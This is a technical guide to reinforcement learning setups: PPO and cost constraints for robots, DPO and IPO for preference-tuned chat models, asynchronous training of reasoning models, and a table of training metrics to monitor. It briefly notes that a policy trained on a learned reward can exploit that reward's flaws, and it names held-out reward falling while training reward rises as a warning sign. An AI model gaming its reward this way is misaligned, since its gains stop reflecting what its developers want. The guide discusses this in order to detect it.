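PPO with a value network is a sensible start for a robot, together with the secondary code details that Engstrom and colleagues found so important. TRPO is a realistic alternative because its extra calculations take little compute in a network with a few thousand weights. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy has no purpose when training begins from a random policy. It makes sense if the robot later continues learning on hardware, because the policy from simulation is then worth protecting.

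Limits on torque, temperature or collisions should be handled with a cost constraint. Given the Safety Gym results, a Lagrangian multiplier is a better default than CPO, although it can reduce reward a lot. The threshold in simulation should be stricter than the real limit because some simulated forces will be wrong. A constraint on average cost also allows rare severe violations, so a separate controller should cut the power when a joint approaches its physical limit.

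Testing requires episodes beyond those used for training. To show with 95% confidence that a robot falls in fewer than 1% of episodes, engineers need about 300 episodes without a fall. A simulator can run these quickly, but the same test may take days on hardware.

### A chat model trained on a fixed set of preferences

DPO is the simplest option when the dataset is fixed. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it can need as little as 112 GB of memory, compared with 252 GB for PPO. Responses written by other models may be very unlikely under the starting model, so it helps to fine-tune that model on the preferred responses before running DPO.

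When each pair of responses has only one label, IPO or early stopping is safer than plain DPO. Collecting several labels per pair would be better still if the budget allows. Engineers should also track the log-probability of the preferred responses, which can fall while the loss improves, and have people read the model's answers to held-out prompts.

A developer with a fixed set of preference pairs can still fit a reward model to them and use it to score new responses, either for reinforcement learning with PPO or for regenerating DPO's pairs at intervals. The policy then trains on fresh data, but it can also exploit flaws in the learned reward. The extra computation would be worthwhile mainly when answers to held-out prompts stop improving under ordinary DPO.

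### A large reasoning model trained asynchronously

When generators run continuously during training, the data are always somewhat old. According to *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), each stored response then needs the generator's log-probability for every sampled token, the version of the policy that produced it, and the original reward. These records take little space. For 4,096 responses of 16,000 tokens, token IDs and log-probabilities take about 0.5 GB. Keeping the 20 most likely tokens at each position takes about 8 GB, compared with 20 TB for the whole vocabulary.

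The recorded probability must be the probability with which the generator sampled the token. If the generator samples only from the most likely tokens, and these hold 80% of the probability, a token whose full probability is 40% has a 50% chance of being sampled. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records the probability after the restriction and separately recomputes the full probability with the training software. It clips the policy ratio first, then applies a weight for the difference between the generator and the training software. No weight can correct for tokens that the generator could never sample.

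A group baseline suits this case because the model can attempt each problem several times and its answers can be checked automatically. The reference penalty can start at zero, although Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs are a reason to try a small one if training becomes unstable. Mixture-of-experts models also need routing replay or another way to keep the two programs consistent.

The choice of limit is less clear because the evidence on CISPO's stability conflicts. A team planning a very expensive run should compare CISPO and DPPO in a pilot that uses the same numerical precision, model type and data age as the full run. If the pilot uses a small dense model at a different precision, the team could easily pick the wrong one.

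### What to monitor

Shen and colleagues suggest tracing a failure either to the trajectories, meaning how training samples, reuses and limits them, or to the reward. The usual measurements help to tell these apart:

| Quantity | Warning sign | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the rollout policy, on fresh data before any update | Steady growth | Higher precision, routing replay or corrected sampling records |
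| Divergence from the rollout policy, after the last update on a batch | Steady growth | A lower learning rate, fewer updates per batch or fresher data |
| Clipped fraction | A sudden rise | The same remedies, after checking which tokens the limit affects |
| Entropy | A rapid fall | More room for rare tokens, or a larger and more varied batch |
| Gradient norm | Repeated spikes | Inspection of extreme ratios and of tokens in wrong answers |
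| Held-out reward | A fall while the training reward rises | Early stopping, a stronger reference penalty or a better reward |

Any divergence measured before the first update must come from the software, because the policy has not yet changed. Engineers should record the largest divergence as well as the average.

The clipped fraction is comparable only within one method, because GSPO normally clips far more tokens than GRPO. When the fraction is near zero, the learning rate mainly limits the size of policy updates, so adjusting the clipping range will have little effect.

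Entropy is a weaker signal, as ScaleRL's batch-size runs showed. A fall in entropy alone is not a reason to stop a run that is still improving on held-out problems.

When the gradient norm spikes, it is often worth inspecting individual tokens. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* limits log-ratios to between −20 and 20, which prevents numerical overflow but does not keep updates small, because a log-ratio of 20 is still a ratio of about 485 million.

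The held-out reward should come from a source not used in training, such as human comparisons for a chat model or new problems for a reasoning model. If both it and the training reward stall, the cause may be that most groups now contain only correct or only wrong answers. In that case, changing the mix of problems is the remedy.
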